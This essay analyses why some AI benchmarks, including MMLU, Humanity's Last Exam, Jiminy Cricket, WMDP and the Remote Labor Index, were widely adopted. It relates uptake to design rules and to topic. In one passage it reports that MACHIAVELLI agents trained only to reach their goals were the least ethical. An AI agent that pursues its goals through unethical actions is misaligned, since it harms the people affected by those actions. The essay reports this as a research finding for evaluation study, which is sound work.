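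Researchers usually train a model separately on each part of ETHICS before testing it. *EALM* (2023) describes this structure as a challenge for models and rebuilds the whole dataset as questions and answers.

Models can be tested on MMLU without being trained on it first. Students gathered its questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical and graduate entrance exams. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explain that they chose multiple choice because free-form writing is notoriously hard to score and has no standard metric, although some researchers thought language evaluation should move to it.

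To score a model on MMLU, the evaluation code shows it up to five solved examples from the same subject, then a new question. The code compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so nobody has to interpret free text or pay a judge. The paper gives the exact wording of the prompt, which may be why researchers still run MMLU much as its builders did, which is not true of most older benchmarks.

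This method suited the laboratories that were building ever larger models. Only the largest of the four GPT-3 models in the launch paper scored clearly above chance, so MMLU showed the gains from extra size. Wei credits Gopher, Chinchilla and Flan-PaLM, all from DeepMind or Google, with promoting MMLU, and he calls it those companies' favourite benchmark.

MMLU's large test set made smaller gains easier to detect. *UL2* (2022) reports an MMLU score of 39.2% for Google's 20-billion-parameter model of the same name, compared with 36.9% for the better version of an earlier model, T0. That gap is more than 300 questions on MMLU's test set, or about four standard errors, but would be fewer than four questions on a benchmark the size of HumanEval.

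Human scores also helped readers interpret MMLU results. People without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 89.8% for experts, though part of that estimate was an educated guess. Leading models have since passed 90%, so MMLU can no longer separate them. It is still used to check that a change to a model has not damaged its general ability, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does. MMLU's name has also influenced other titles, such as *Measuring Massive Multitask Decision Making* (*MMDM*, 2026).

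MMLU and ETHICS also differ in topic and in the need for training, but the effects of these two differences are hard to separate because the field moved towards prompting general models just as both benchmarks appeared. MMLU includes a set of moral scenarios taken from ETHICS, so every laboratory that ran MMLU also ran a small part of ETHICS. This shows that an unpopular topic can get tested if it is part of a convenient benchmark, although the laboratories needed those questions only to calculate the average score. Comparing the number of papers that use ETHICS with the number that use EALM's version would better test whether the format was the obstacle.

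### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the success of MMLU had created an opening for a harder exam of the same breadth. The Center built one with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, from hummingbird tendons to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

Humanity's Last Exam collected questions through a public contest. The 50 best earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. With only 550 prizes for 2,500 accepted questions, most questions could earn their contributors co-authorship but no money.

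Each question first went to several leading models. It advanced only if they failed to answer it correctly, which for multiple-choice questions meant doing worse on average than random guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the remaining questions, and organisers or expert reviewers made the final selection. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Roughly one in five of those reached the public benchmark.

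Questions with wrong reference answers were likely to pass the filter, as with any filter of this kind. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers would then need to catch most of them. The builders also invited corrections from the public after release.

Phan and colleagues did not run a second filter to remove questions that models later answered correctly by luck. They warn that small changes in scores near zero therefore mean little.

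The contest was also good publicity, because it gave nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries a reason to tell colleagues about a benchmark that credited them. The title probably helped too. Wei thinks most great benchmarks have "atrocious names", but Humanity's Last Exam needs no explanation in a headline. The title is an overstatement, though, and Phan and colleagues write that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do independent research.

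Developers quickly adopted the benchmark. Google, xAI and OpenAI reported scores on it when they launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, and Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Yet the launch paper tested existing models without offering a better method, which broke one of Hendrycks and Woodside's rules. A benchmark probably doesn't need to come with a better method when it is meant for companies that release new models every few months.

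It is hard to say how much the money mattered. Prize money paid for difficult questions, the partner and the contributors brought attention, and Hendrycks was by then well known. But developers also needed a replacement for MMLU, and a cheaper exam of similar quality might have met that need. A benchmark builder without half a million dollars can still offer contributors co-authorship, as this exam did.

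### Jiminy Cricket

Jiminy Cricket was carefully made but seems to have attracted little use. It does not appear in Wei's list or in the major model announcements, though this is weaker evidence than a count of papers would be. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) turned 25 text adventures from the 1980s into a test of whether an agent can make progress without behaving badly. The player types commands such as "open door", and the game describes what happens.

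A team of students learned the games' programming language, then spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code and annotating the places where an action helps or harms someone. They rated the severity of each harmful action from 1 to 3. With these annotations, the program could score any action automatically, however unusual the player's route.

The launch paper also showed that progress was possible, as advised. Its baseline was CALM, an existing agent that uses a language model to propose commands and learns by trial and error which ones earn points. The better method added a second model, trained on ETHICS, that recognises immoral actions. If this model's score for an action passed a threshold, the agent subtracted a large penalty from the action's estimated value and so almost never chose it.

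| Player | Immorality | Games completed | Relative immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the moral filter | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

Immorality is the total severity of the harmful actions in an episode, and relative immorality divides this by the percentage of the game completed. The filter reduced both by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives the first reduction as 64%, which does not match its own table.)

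Improving on this took a lot of work. Each method needed 125 experiments, one for each combination of 25 games and five starting points. A CALM agent trained for up to 15,000 steps in eight parallel copies of the game, or up to 15 million actions per method across all the experiments. Few people had experience with both language models and trial-and-error learning in text games, and Hendrycks and Woodside later warned against benchmarks that require several specialisms.

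The scores are also hard to explain, since few people would know what a relative immorality of 0.52 means. The human expert had by far the most immorality but the least relative immorality among these four players, because the expert finished the games. An agent could therefore improve its relative score by playing better, without becoming more careful about harm. For this reason, the SafeBench rules, which the Center wrote later, asked entrants to keep safety and general ability separate.

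The workload and the small number of specialists are probably the main reasons for the low uptake. The topic probably also contributed, because an agent that could complete less than 4% of an old computer game was far from being a product whose moral behavior would concern a company.

MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, removed part of the difficulty. According to *AI Deception* (2023), the agent reads a story and picks its next action from a menu, so a general language model can play without learning which commands the game accepts. Agents trained only to reach their goals were the most successful and the least ethical, which is an easy trade-off to grasp. But measuring a trade-off takes at least two numbers, so it is hard to rank two agents when one scores higher and the other does less harm.

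### WMDP and the Remote Labor Index

Comparing WMDP with the Remote Labor Index helps separate the effects of a benchmark's topic from those of its design. WMDP covers a narrow safety topic in a simple format, while the Remote Labor Index covers a topic of very wide interest but is laborious to run.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Researchers use it to study unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. They modify the model, then check that its WMDP accuracy has fallen and its MMLU accuracy has not. The paper included an unlearning method, RMU, that others could try to beat.

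Researchers still use WMDP to compare methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compares its method with RMU on two small models and reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy. A group with modest resources can run this kind of comparison. Some developers also use WMDP. xAI reported WMDP scores in its model card for Grok 4, though this is weak evidence of independent interest because Hendrycks advises the company.

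For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought or got permission to use 240 real projects, such as floor plans, animations and small games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the professional's.

Three people assess every project, at an average of 11.4 minutes each. For the 230 projects in the private test set, that is

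230 × 3 × 11.4 minutes ≈ 131 hours

for one agent. This goes against Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to avoid human graders, but Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists first. They found that an agent's work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they accepted the cost to keep the test realistic.

The small number of projects makes the main score coarse. At launch, the best of the six agents completed about six projects and the worst about two. The builders therefore also had evaluators compare agents' work in pairs, which revealed differences between agents that failed almost every project. This adds labour, since comparing two agents on every project takes about 200 hours.

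Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but chance agreement is also high when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. The builders expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, which would make reliable scores more expensive.

Outsiders can run only the ten public projects, so they depend on the builders for a full result. The benchmark can still influence people who never run it, because readers interested in the labour market need only the published percentage. For example, *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), which examines measures of how exposed jobs are to AI, cites the benchmark.

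### Design or topic

The next table marks each benchmark against five of the rules in the Center for AI Safety guide. The marks involve some judgement, particularly where a benchmark only partly follows a rule.

| Benchmark | Thousands of test items | Familiar metric | One headline number | Better method at launch | No training or human grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
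| MMLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| WMDP | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ETHICS | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| MACHIAVELLI | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Jiminy Cricket | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Remote Labor Index | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The four benchmarks with the highest marks are also the four that other groups have run most. If marks were unrelated to uptake, the chance of this would be 1 in 70. MATH is the clearest example of a benchmark that follows the rules. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) presents 12,500 competition problems, each with a single final answer that a program can check. Models have saturated MATH, but researchers still refer to it, as in *CrowdMath* (2026).

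Hendrycks and Woodside drafted their guide in 2022, after the first four benchmarks had appeared. They presumably learned some of the rules from MMLU and MATH, and perhaps from the difficulties of Jiminy Cricket, so these cases aren't independent support for the advice. Only the four later benchmarks can test it. WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam followed the advice more closely than the other two and attracted more users, but there is a one-in-six chance that the two most used of four benchmarks would also be the two that followed it most closely, even if the advice had no effect.

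A benchmark's topic explains its uptake nearly as well as its design does. MMLU, MATH, Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index measure broad ability, while the other four concern ethics or safety. If uptake means prominence in model announcements, MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam are the successes. By that measure, topic gives the wrong prediction only for the Remote Labor Index, and the design rules only for WMDP. If uptake also includes research by outside groups, WMDP counts as a success too, and design predicts uptake better than topic.

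Companies have a commercial reason to prefer benchmarks of broad ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that benchmarks have traditionally been linked to maximising capability, whereas safety benchmarks focus on reducing risk. A high score on an expert exam helps to sell a model. A low WMDP score does little to sell one, and a high score suggests that the model could help someone build a weapon.

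Most plausibly, a benchmark's topic limits how many people might use it, and its design affects how many of them do. WMDP reached much of a small field because it was easy to run. Jiminy Cricket also had a small audience, but it was demanding to use. A simpler version might have attracted more papers on moral behaviour, but it would hardly have become as widely used as MMLU.

Hendrycks and Woodside tell benchmark builders to temper their expectations, and they don't claim that their rules guarantee success. They also advise builders to keep producing good research on a benchmark after its release. Hendrycks's group did this for ETHICS by using it to train the moral filter in Jiminy Cricket, but ETHICS did not become a standard test.
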